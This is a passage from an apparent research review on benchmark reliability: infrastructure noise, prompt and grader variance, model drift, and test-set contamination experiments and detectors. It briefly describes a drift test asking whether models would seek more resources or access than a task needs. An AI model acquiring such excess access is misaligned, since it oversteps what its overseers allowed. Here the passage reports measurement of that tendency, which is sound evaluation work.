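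Kaplan also included a method that should not affect quality, in which a compressed model proposes each word and the full model accepts or replaces it. The rule for doing so keeps the probabilities the same as if the full model had worked alone. Any real difference in quality would therefore mean that the software was faulty, and this check exposed two faults during development. In the final experiment, the difference was 0.05 points on Alibaba's model and −0.14 on one from Meta. The interval for the Meta model just excluded zero, so the difference could be chance or a small remaining fault.

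### Memory and processing power

Agents that write and run programs also depend on the computer they work on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic tried six settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit.

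Under the strict limit, the system stopped any run that exceeded its memory limit even for a moment, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With three times the recommended resources, the error rate fell to 2.1%, but the model's success rate didn't change significantly because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Removing the limit altogether reduced errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points. Even if every run that avoided an error had succeeded, this would explain only 1.6 points of the gain, so the rest must have come from approaches that the limit had ruled out. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strict one.

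A memory limit can therefore change which skill the benchmark measures. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large collection of standard software. Under a tight limit, the installation uses up the memory before they have written any code. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of them ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory. Anthropic recommends a limit loose enough to prevent accidental crashes but tight enough to leave scores roughly unchanged, which on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was about three times the benchmark's recommended amount. Terminal-Bench's maintainers followed this method for version 4.0 and report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

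Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on such benchmarks unless the set-ups match. It repeated its main finding on several Claude models but hasn't rigorously tested models from other companies.

### Error bars that include the set-up

Messing treats prompts and graders much as other researchers treat questions, as choices that could have turned out differently. An evaluator runs a small pilot with several of each and estimates how much they contribute to the variance. Leaving out the ways in which they interact, the variance of the final score is:

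variance = question variance/N + prompt variance/V + grader variance/J

Here N, V and J are the numbers of questions, prompts and graders. Adding questions shrinks only the first term, so an evaluator who uses one prompt and one grader can't reduce the other two.

Messing demonstrated this on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Three graders scored every match with five prompts each, and he treated the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. He then drew random samples of matches and calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals using one grader and one prompt. With 100 matches, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. With 2,000 matches, they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for a single grader and prompt.

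An earlier version of Messing's paper reported that the usual standard errors were 40% to 60% too small. The current version reports 53% to 70% for its tasks on safety and ideology. If a standard error is half as large as it should be, a 95% interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time. But Messing's percentages come from a few tasks, several of which use language models as graders, so they don't apply to every benchmark. The usual standard error is also correct if the aim is only to estimate the score with one exact prompt and grader.

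Messing also re-examined Terminal-Bench 2.0, using 22,198 runs of 17 models in six scaffolds. The benchmark's published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. After he accounted for the choice of tasks and scaffold, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

He estimated that how well a particular model suits a particular scaffold typically moves its score by 3.5 points. When two models share one scaffold, this adds a standard error of √2 × 3.5, or about 5 points, to the difference between their scores. A lead of less than about 10 points might therefore disappear with another scaffold. Averaging over six scaffolds would reduce the added error to 2 points.

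### Different versions under one name

Developers can update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

In a similar comparison in 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. GPT-4 seemed to have lost most of its ability to recognise prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the test contained only primes. If an update switched a model from calling every number prime to calling every number composite (not prime), its score would fall from full marks to zero, even though neither version could tell primes from composites.

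The table shows what would happen with three invented models, two of which ignore the number they are given.

| Model | Score on primes | Score on composites | Score on equal numbers of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "prime" 95% of the time | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Answers "composite" 95% of the time | 5% | 95% | 50% |
| Can usually tell them apart | 90% | 90% | 90% |

On primes alone, the first model scores higher than the third, even though only the third has any skill. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, the first two score at chance. Evaluators should still publish the scores for primes and composites separately, because a change in a model's default answer can matter to its users even if its ability is the same.

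Running the same version twice would not have revealed this problem. Chen and colleagues checked how often a version disagreed with itself, which Kaplan reports as 2.8% and 7.0%. The change they saw was far too large to be chance, but the questions couldn't show whether it was a change in ability.

### Testing for drift with known changes

Kaplan's October 2026 test measures drift, a change in how a model tends to behave, but the same design would work for a capability test. One part has 30 questions about whether a model would take more resources or access than its task needs. Each has six related wordings, so Kaplan counts 30 independent questions rather than 180.

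When he compared models with themselves across 40 models and settings, the two sets of answers differed by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The 95% intervals excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

To make the known changes, he trained each copy of a small model on 6,000 medical questions, a chosen share of which had harmful answers. He compared each copy with one trained only on correct answers, since any extra training can change a model's behaviour. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points.

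| Harmful share of the training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

Kaplan also reports the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time. This is 2.8 standard errors, which was about 3 points with reasoning on and 8 with it off. Published studies often look for much smaller changes. Distinguishing a 0.4% rate of bad answers from a 0.9% rate would take about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

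When the test finds no change, Kaplan gives an upper limit on the size of any change it could have missed. With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers was within 3 points of the copy trained on correct ones. That limit applies only to the setting he tested, since the same copy was 30 points worse with reasoning off.

Rented computers add another source of error. The unmodified model's results varied by up to about 3 points between servers, as much as the smallest change the test could reliably detect with reasoning turned on. An evaluator who compares a new version with results saved earlier could therefore mistake a change of server for a change in the model. Running both versions on the same server avoids this, but it is possible only if the developer still offers the old version.

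## Experiments that put test questions into training data

Test questions that leak into a model's training text can raise its score, but the increase is hard to measure. Outsiders usually cannot tell which questions a released model has seen. Even if they could, comparing its results on seen and unseen questions might mislead them, because questions that many websites copy may also be easier.

Researchers can avoid both problems by training a model themselves and adding test questions to its training data. They then know which questions they added, how often and when. If they chose the questions at random, only their presence in the training data or chance can explain a higher score on them than on the questions left out.

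Researchers who run these experiments need a comparison, either a second model trained without the questions or other questions kept out of the same model's training. Using held-out questions avoids training a second model, but the planted questions must not help the model answer them. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Sebastian Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicates in the benchmarks they used. PiQA, a test of practical common sense, contains two questions about how to close a cabinet, one with the answer "push the door shut" and the other with "shut the door". After removing such pairs, they trained one heavily contaminated model and one clean one. The contaminated model scored 42.2% on the held-out questions and the clean one scored 41.9%, so the planted questions did not detectably help.

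### Copies, model size and other training text

Bordt and colleagues trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. They scattered questions and correct answers from seven multiple-choice benchmarks through the training text, repeating each question 4, 12, 32 or 144 times. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla" ratio, named after the model whose developers recommended it. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

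| Parameters | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Putting four copies of each test question in the training data raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the largest model's by about 16, even though the copies made up a much smaller share of the largest model's training text. Each question appeared about once every 8 billion tokens in that text, compared with about once every 620 million for the smallest model.

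For a model of a given size, leaked test questions raise the score less when it trains on more text. Twelve copies of each question raised the 124-million-parameter model's score by 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, but had no detectable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 210 billion tokens, which is seven times the Chinchilla amount. Four copies raised the score by about 1 point, and 144 copies raised it by 19.

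*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. When the models were trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of the test questions was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks. With 500 billion tokens, the same number of copies had less effect.

So a leak can have a large effect in one model and none in another. Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Contamination Paradox*, explain this by a model's capacity, meaning its number of parameters, and its incentive to memorise the test. Training adjusts a model to predict all of its text better, and memorising a test improves those predictions very little if the test is a tiny part of the text. *The Contamination Paradox* therefore measures a leak by its dose:

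dose = copies × tokens in the test / tokens in all the training text

Bordt and colleagues estimate that 10,000 of their questions contain about 0.5 million tokens. Four copies make up 0.013% of the 15.5 billion tokens used to train the 774-million-parameter model. Meta's Llama 3 models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, and about 3,900 copies would be needed to make up the same percentage of that data.

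The gain depends on the model's size as well as the dose, since larger models gain more from smaller doses. Adding other text to the training data dilutes the test questions only if the number of copies stays fixed. A developer who collects ten times as much text from the web may also collect ten times as many copies of a popular question, which leaves the dose unchanged.

### Early and late leaks

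Bordt and colleagues also planted questions only during an early part of training, between one and two times the Chinchilla amount, and then continued with clean text. The advantage on the planted questions was large at first but disappeared after further training on five times the Chinchilla amount, even for questions planted 144 times. When they kept repeating the same 100 million tokens of clean text instead of using new text, part of the advantage remained.

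A similar test used OLMo-7B, a model whose code and training data are public. Adding four copies of each of four benchmarks to its training data raised its average score by 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, although about 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks.

One cause of this forgetting is weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. This also shrinks whatever earlier steps contributed. With a constant learning rate γ and a weight decay setting λ, the share of a contribution that is left after T steps is:

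share left = (1 − γλ)^T

If γ is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of a contribution, and it takes about 153,500 steps to reduce the contribution to 1% of its original size. The smallest model in the experiments forgot faster than this. Bordt and colleagues applied the calculation to the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and concluded that it had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. The calculation gives much weaker evidence that the model forgot the other 90%. Early text can also have a lasting effect by changing what the model learns from later text.

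Wei and colleagues and Bordt and colleagues both found that early leaks matter least, but they differ on whether leaks late in training or throughout it matter most. When Wei and colleagues confined the planted text to the first quarter of training, the model had not memorised it by the end. When they confined it to the last quarter, the model memorised more than one that saw the text throughout. Bordt and colleagues instead found larger gains on questions whose copies were spread evenly through training than on those whose copies were concentrated near the end. However, they had placed every copy at random and compared questions whose copies happened to fall early, late or evenly, which is a much weaker contrast than moving every copy into the last quarter.

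### Long written answers

In a multiple-choice test scored by probability, the model only has to assign the correct option the highest probability. A written solution can run to hundreds of tokens, and a model reciting it from memory can make a mistake at any of them.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied the effect of training on test questions using MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on data containing up to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems and their worked solutions. With ten copies or fewer, the models solved almost none of the problems. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. For comparison, four copies of multiple-choice test questions raised the score of Bordt's 350-million-parameter model by 11 points.

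A hundred copies of MATH made up about 2% of the largest model's training text. It would take more than 200,000 copies to make up the same share of a training run of 15 trillion tokens.

Even one copy made the models better at predicting the text of the solutions. Researchers measure prediction by the loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct next token a higher probability. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted this curve for each number of copies:

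loss = F + k × C^(−s)

Here C is the computation used in training, k and s are fitted numbers, and F is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. F was 3.594 without a leak and 0.0347 with 316 leaked copies, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 3% and 97% for each correct token. Nearly all the models trained with one copy had a loss below 3.594, so by this measure one leaked copy lowers loss more than unlimited computation on clean text would.

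That conclusion requires indefinitely extending a curve fitted to five very small models. Models that can solve new competition problems almost certainly give the correct tokens a typical probability well above 3%, so 3.594 is unlikely to be a real limit.

The researchers also worked out how the length of a solution affects the chance of reciting it. That chance is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If each had a probability of 99%, the model would recite a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In practice, a model often becomes more certain as it goes along. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at token t was usually close to E + A × t^(−α), where E, A and α depend on the model and the number of copies. Adding up the losses over T tokens gives the probability of reciting the whole solution:

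P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α))

The table applies this formula to invented values, with A set to 0.1 throughout.

| Uncertainty about the next token | E | α | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never falls below a fixed level | 0.02 | 1.5 | 12% | 0.03% |
| Fades slowly | 0 | 0.5 | 17% | 2% |
| Fades quickly | 0 | 1.5 | 84% | 83% |

Heavily contaminated models came closest to the last row, where length hardly matters.

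Temperature also had a large effect. Scores were stable up to a temperature of about 0.56, but at a temperature of 1, models trained on 1,000 copies scored as little as one fortieth of their score at 0. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum" that separates memory from skill, but this probably does not hold for stronger models. Their models had practically no mathematical skill, so one wrong token usually ruined the answer. A capable model can often recover from a wrong token. It can also write its own solution and take only the final answer, which may be a single number, from memory.

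### Reworded questions and missing answers

When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed their numbers, the same models' scores fell to practically zero, however many copies of the original problems they had seen. Wei and colleagues added reworded questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, to the training data, and their models could not answer the originals. They also added multiple-choice versions of questions from WinoGrande, which asks which word fits a sentence. When they tested the same questions as fill-in-the-blank sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies in the training data rose.

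Larger models have gained a lot from training on reworded test questions, so these results do not show that a reworded leak is harmless. Bordt and colleagues cite work by Yang and others in which a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters gained more than 20 points from such training. Bordt and colleagues left rewording out of their own experiments because small models would probably understate its effect.

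Wei and colleagues also found some evidence that models recall facts better after training on varied rewordings than on exact copies. They put invented biographies into the training data, then asked for personal details, giving only the person's name. An 8-billion-parameter model did better with the rewordings when the number of copies was high.

Training on a reworded test may still help most with that wording. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares models' scores on original and reworded questions. Tuning on the original test shifted the gap between the two scores by 0.187 in favour of the original questions, while tuning on the reworded test shifted it by 0.091 in favour of the reworded ones. Tuning on legitimate practice questions hardly changed the gap.

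Test questions can also leak onto the web without their answers. Bordt and colleagues found a science question about building an icehouse in their ordinary training text, followed by four options with no indication of which was correct. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jiang and others (2024) planted benchmark items with and without answers. Scores rose significantly when the answers were included. A question alone could still make a model more familiar with the topic or format, but it does not reveal the answer, so counting every matching question as a full leak would overstate the problem.

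### Leaks that resurface and leaks in later training

Most experiments so far concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of general text. Developers then usually tune the model on examples of good answers (supervised tuning) and often use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

The effect of leaked test questions can seem to disappear during pretraining and then return in post-training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four existing models of 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion more tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and MBPP, a programming test. The contaminated versions' advantage over the clean ones jumped and then shrank almost to nothing. After supervised tuning or reinforcement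 learning on data without the test questions, it rose again, to more than 2 points in nearly every case and at most 4.

The largest of these gaps is about the size of its margin of error. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so if two models each score around 60%, the 95% margin for the difference is about 3.7 points. Nearly all the gaps do point the same way, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But each comparison involves only one contaminated and one clean training run, and the margin doesn't account for differences between runs.

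Reinforcement learning also gave the contaminated models a smaller advantage on two tests that Kocyigit and Yildirim had not put in the training data. They interpret this as a partly genuine improvement. The evidence for mathematics is ambiguous, because GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, and training on the originals might help a model answer them. The programming test, HumanEval, does not have this problem.

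Schaeffer and colleagues found that supervised tuning can also reduce the effect of leaked test questions. Tuning on MATH's practice problems improved predictions of the test solutions in models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test, but worsened them in models that had seen more. Their models were much smaller and often far more contaminated, and they measured loss rather than correct answers, so the two results may both be right. When a small model has memorised a test, its predictions can get much worse if tuning overwrites part of what it memorised.

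Leaks during tuning itself can have larger effects, such as the average gain of 10.8 points from the six planted benchmarks mentioned earlier.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, designed an experiment to isolate the effect of exposure from everything else. He created 2,048 small database and programming tasks, each with four possible values and an arbitrary code. Only one value makes the program work, and nothing in the task reveals which. He then tuned two versions of each model, giving one version the answers to half the tasks and the other version the answers to the rest. Each task therefore has a score from a version that saw its answer and a score from one that did not, and the effect is the average difference between them:

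effect = average over tasks of (score with exposure − score without exposure)

| Model | Type of task | Without exposure | With exposure | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 |

Without exposure, models score no better than they would by guessing among four options, which confirms that they could not work out the answers. Differences in difficulty between tasks cannot explain the effect of exposure, because each task is tested both with and without it.

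The gains also persisted after rewording (3.2 to 10.3 points) and after changes to the names and structure of the data (2.8 to 5.6 points). But every version of a task kept the same code, which gave the model an exact cue for the answer. Remembering an answer from such a cue is much easier than recognising a reworded mathematics problem. The size of the effect also depends on Singh's choices, such as repeating each training record 32 times. He presents it as the effect of this kind of exposure during tuning, not as an estimate of the effect of leaks from the web.

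Researchers have also planted test questions in the training data for reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) describes adding half the questions from two years of the AIME mathematics exam to a large set of training problems. The purpose was to test methods for detecting contamination, not to measure how much it raises scores.

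### From small models to frontier models

Several teams have found that larger models gain more from the same number of copies of a test question, and that additional training text reduces the effect of leaked questions. These patterns hold from tens of millions of parameters to 8 billion, so they probably continue in some form in larger models. The exact numbers carry over less well, since a threshold of 100 copies found in models that cannot do mathematics is a poor guide to the threshold for a model that can.

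The argument that modern models forget leaked test questions is also weaker for the largest models. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version trained on more than ten times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, well into the range where Bordt and colleagues saw the effect of leaks fade. The 405-billion-parameter version trained on about the same amount of text, but this was less than twice its Chinchilla-optimal amount, at about 37 tokens per parameter.

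On the other hand, a strong model has less to gain, because remembering an answer only helps if the model would otherwise have got the question wrong. Let *a* be the model's accuracy without the leak, *q* the share of questions that leaked, and *r* the chance that it remembers a leaked answer. If questions leak regardless of difficulty, then:

gain = (1 − a) × q × r

If 30% of the questions leaked and a model remembers half of the leaked answers, its score rises by 7.5 points if its true accuracy is 50%, but by only 1.5 points if its true accuracy is 90%. The gain could be much larger if the hard questions are the ones that leaked. With the same leak and recall rates, the stronger model would gain 5 points if the leaked questions included every question it would otherwise fail, which is a tenth of the test.

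## Detecting test questions in the training of released models

The methods for detecting whether a released model trained on test questions depend on how much its developer shares. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) groups these methods by the access they require. White-box methods need the training data or full access to the model, gray-box methods need the probability that the model gives each token, and black-box methods need only the model's written replies.

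### Searching the training data

Anyone who has the training data can search it for the test questions. The usual method cuts each question into overlapping runs of words, called n-grams, and searches the training text for each run. For example, the question "A shop sells pens at three for two euros. How much do twelve pens cost?" contains 11 runs of five words, and an exact copy in the training text would match all of them. The rewording "Pens cost two euros for three. What is the price of a dozen?" would match none, although a model that had memorised its answer would have the answer to the original.

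Short runs produce false alarms because they match ordinary phrases, while long runs miss copies with a few changed words. Cheng and colleagues describe variants that tolerate a limited number of mismatches or count only the longest matching stretch. These help with small edits but not with full rewording or translation.

To find reworded copies, researchers use a model that turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A program picks out the training passages whose lists are closest to each test question's. The two pen questions would have similar lists, but so would an ordinary exercise about the price of pencils, so someone has to decide how close counts as a leak. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that the public training data of the model Olmo 3 include text that works much like questions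 from major reasoning benchmarks. Training on such text can raise a benchmark score without a matching improvement in reasoning elsewhere, even if no test question leaked.

### A model trained on reworded GPQA questions

Soofi S is a model with about 30 billion parameters from a publicly funded German consortium. Its developers trained it partly on QA-base, a public dataset that was supposed to contain reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks. In July 2026, shortly after the release, outsiders found that the dataset also contained reworded GPQA questions, including some from GPQA Diamond, in English and German. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) gives the developers' account of the leak.

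Droste and colleagues traced the mistake to a label. Many benchmarks have a part labelled "train", for practice, and a separate part for testing. GPQA has only test questions, but the website that hosts them labels them "train" by default. The developers' program selected data by label, so it took the whole test. A further check found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, none of which the developers had used to evaluate the model.

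The developers had followed the model's scores during this stage of training and noticed nothing unusual. Its score on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% (from 64 to 86 of the 198 questions), while its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose by 18.3 points. The leaked questions were only part of QA-base, which itself made up about 0.05% of the data for this stage.

Nobody knows how much of the 11-point rise came from the leak, because the stage also added a lot of legitimate science and mathematics text. To measure the leak's effect, someone would have to repeat the stage without the leaked questions. That would take a lot of compute, since the stage accounts for about a quarter of the text in a training run that took about 253,000 GPU-hours.

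The developers removed GPQA from their results and recalculated the averages of all 16 models in their comparison. Instead of relying on labels, they now check each dataset against a list of the parts that its original publication designates for training, which fixes the cause of this leak. They now also search the final training data for n-grams from every test they use. This search should catch exact copies, but it would probably have missed many of the reworded questions in QA-base.

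According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), project members see the incident as evidence for openness, since outsiders could find the leak only because the data was public. That seems right, because a developer with private data could make the same labelling mistake and outsiders would see only a gradually rising score.

### Canary strings

Benchmark publishers can make their files easier to filter out of training data by giving every file the same canary string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. Developers can then find and discard any training document that contains the string with a simple search. After its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended password protection for benchmark files posted online and strict filtering by canary strings.

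A canary string protects only the documents that contain it. Someone who copies a question into a blog post will usually leave the string out, as will a program that rewords or translates the question. Canary strings also can't do much for SWE-bench, because its problem reports and repairs were public before the benchmark existed, so the original pages don't contain a string. Developers also choose whether to filter out documents that contain the string, and outsiders can't confirm that a developer did so unless the training data are public.

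The string is also a crude detector of test questions in training data. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, the model has almost certainly trained on a document that contains it. But that document might have been a web page about the benchmark rather than the benchmark itself, and a model that can't complete the string may still have trained on the questions.

### Surprise at the test text

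Without the training data, an auditor can check whether the model predicts the test suspiciously well. Training on a text lowers its surprise, which is the average of −log(p) over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. This is the same loss as in the planted-leak experiments. The surprise is 0.7 if the model gave every token a probability of 50%, and 3.0 if it gave every token 5%.

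Simple or conventional text also has low surprise, even if the model was not trained on it. One correction compares the surprise with how far an ordinary file-compression program can shrink the text. Another, called Min-K%, uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities, since text that was not in the training data usually contains a few tokens that are very hard to predict.

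The evidence from a single question is still weak, so newer methods combine many questions. LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect questions with a set that the model has definitely not seen. It calculates several measures of surprise for each text, uses half the texts to learn how best to combine these measures, and uses the other half to test whether the suspect questions are more familiar to the model. The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had not trained on the suspect questions. The method reports a leak when the p-value is below 0.1, so even under ideal conditions it will wrongly flag about one clean benchmark in ten.

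The p-value is valid only if the two sets are alike in every way except that the model may have trained on one of them. If the comparison questions are harder or use a different style, the suspect questions will look familiar to the model even if it never trained on them. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference tries to avoid needing a natural comparison set by training a small model to write imitations of the suspect texts.

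### The published order of the questions

A test that Oren and others published in 2023 checks whether a model trained on a benchmark file by comparing the probability it assigns to the questions in their published order with the probabilities it assigns to other orders. If the published order is arbitrary and the model never trained on the file, that order should not be systematically more probable than any other. A model that did train on the file may assign the published order a higher probability because it learned which question follows which.

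In its simplest form, the auditor calculates the probability that the model gives to the whole file in the published order, then shuffles the questions many times and recalculates it. The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If the published order beats all 99 shuffles, p is 1/100. If the model never saw the file in training, each of the 100 orders is equally likely to rank first, so the published order would do so by chance only 1% of the time. If 12 of 999 shuffles do at least as well as the published order, p is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

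Differences in date, subject or style can't produce a false alarm, because every version contains the same questions. But a false alarm can occur if the published order isn't arbitrary. If the file groups questions by topic, for example, each question helps to predict the next, and even a model that has never seen the file will assign the published order a higher probability. The test also misses leaks in which the model was trained on the questions one at a time, reworded or in a different order, so a high p-value is poor evidence that a model wasn't trained on them.

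### Confidence with and without examples

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) presents Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC). The auditor measures how probable the model finds a question's text, then measures again with another question from the same benchmark placed before it as an example. If the benchmark is unfamiliar, the example usually makes the text more probable, because it shows the model the format and vocabulary. If the model has memorised the benchmark, the example adds little and can interfere with recall. The CoDeC score is the share of questions whose text becomes less probable after the example, and the researchers treat scores above 80% as a warning.

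In tests on models with known training data, CoDeC scored a randomly chosen dataset from a model's training data higher than a randomly chosen unseen dataset 99.9% of the time. Plain surprise did so 75.7% of the time, Min-K% 78.5% and the comparison with file compression 89.6%.

These results probably make CoDeC look better than it is. The seen datasets were parts of the models' large training collections, while the unseen ones were benchmarks, news and websites published after the models' training data ended, so the two groups also differ in date and type of text. A program that only checked for recent dates and names could tell many of them apart without using the model.

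Zawalski and colleagues also ran a better-controlled experiment, measuring the score for the same dataset before and after training a model on it. The score rose above 90% every time, and the dates and style of the text can't explain the rise because the text didn't change. Training on altered versions of questions from MMLU, the general knowledge test, also raised the score for the originals, so CoDeC may detect reworded leaks that n-grams miss.

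But training on some MMLU questions also gave high CoDeC scores to other MMLU questions the model had not seen. CoDeC seems to detect familiarity with a type of question rather than with particular questions. The researchers accept that a high score doesn't prove that a benchmark was in the training data, and they consider this wider sensitivity useful. It is a serious limitation for anyone checking whether the test itself leaked, because developers may legitimately train on a benchmark's official practice questions.

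### Testing the detectors on similar seen and unseen questions

A more demanding check tests detectors on seen and unseen texts from the same source. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) applied this check to LLM Dataset Inference, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference and CoDeC, using 25 models of up to 27 billion parameters. These included general models as well as medical and Polish-language models with known tuning data. For each model, they used the detectors to judge whether it had trained on a dataset's practice questions and whether it had trained on the matching set held back for testing.

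The detectors were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. The table shows the combined published results for each detector alongside the results of always answering "not trained on it". Inconclusive CoDeC scores count as failures.

| Detector | Correct | Correct if the answer is always "not trained on it" |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 | 96 of 144 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 | 28 of 47 |
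| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | 96 of 144 |
| All | 201 of 335 | 220 of 335 |

The rule would never find a leak, so nobody would use it. It does well here because the models had not trained on the text in about two thirds of the cases. Still, only LLM Dataset Inference did slightly better.

That method did best on the Pile, where it was right in 28 of 32 cases. The Pile is a public training collection whose seen and unseen parts are very similar. On OLMo 2, another model with public training data, the method wrongly flagged the practice questions of MMLU and of the reading test DROP at all three model sizes. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that the practice and test questions differ in difficulty or style. The method also missed the practice questions of MedQA, a medical exam, in all seven medical models.

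LLM Dataset Inference found 23 of the 48 datasets on which models had trained and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 96. If a detector with these error rates were used on 100 benchmarks, ten of which had leaked, it would flag about five of the leaked benchmarks and 13 of the clean ones, so most of its flags would be wrong.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed because benchmarks are small. It had only 2,000 texts to learn from, and its imitations were so poor that a simple program could tell them from real text. This difference hid any sign of training. When the researchers used larger comparison sets from the method's inventors, it got 23 of 32 answers right on the Pile, up from 12.

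CoDeC gave high scores to all the Pile texts, whether or not they were in the training data. On OLMo 2, its scores fell as the models got bigger, and they wrongly indicated that the two larger versions had not trained on the practice questions from GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Zawalski and colleagues also found low scores in the largest models and interpreted them as a sign that bigger models generalise better. The OLMo 2 results suggest that a low score may just mean that CoDeC failed to detect the training.

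Zarzecki and colleagues ran all three methods with default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results. They think CoDeC is still useful for comparing many models on one benchmark and looking for outliers. When they compared model families from three companies, Google's Gemma 3 had the lowest CoDeC scores and was the only one that LLM Dataset Inference did not flag on GSM8K's practice questions. They infer that Google probably didn't train Gemma 3 on those questions, but this is weak evidence because both methods often miss real training.

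Detection is harder still with models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, the study with six planted benchmarks, mainly tests whether detectors notice such leaks. The detectors could pick up a leak right after supervised tuning, but a short period of reinforcement learning hid most of the signs. When a model that could already reason well received the leaked questions in a final round of tuning, most detectors did little better than guessing. The tuning also made the model more confident on similar questions it had never seen, so there was little difference between leaked and unseen questions to detect.

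### Asking the model what it remembers

When a company shares neither its training data nor the model's probabilities, an auditor can ask the model for details that it could reproduce only from memory. For example, the auditor can hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask for its exact wording, which can't be worked out by understanding the question, as the right answer can. Zawalski and colleagues cite work in which models recreated a benchmark's questions when given only its name.

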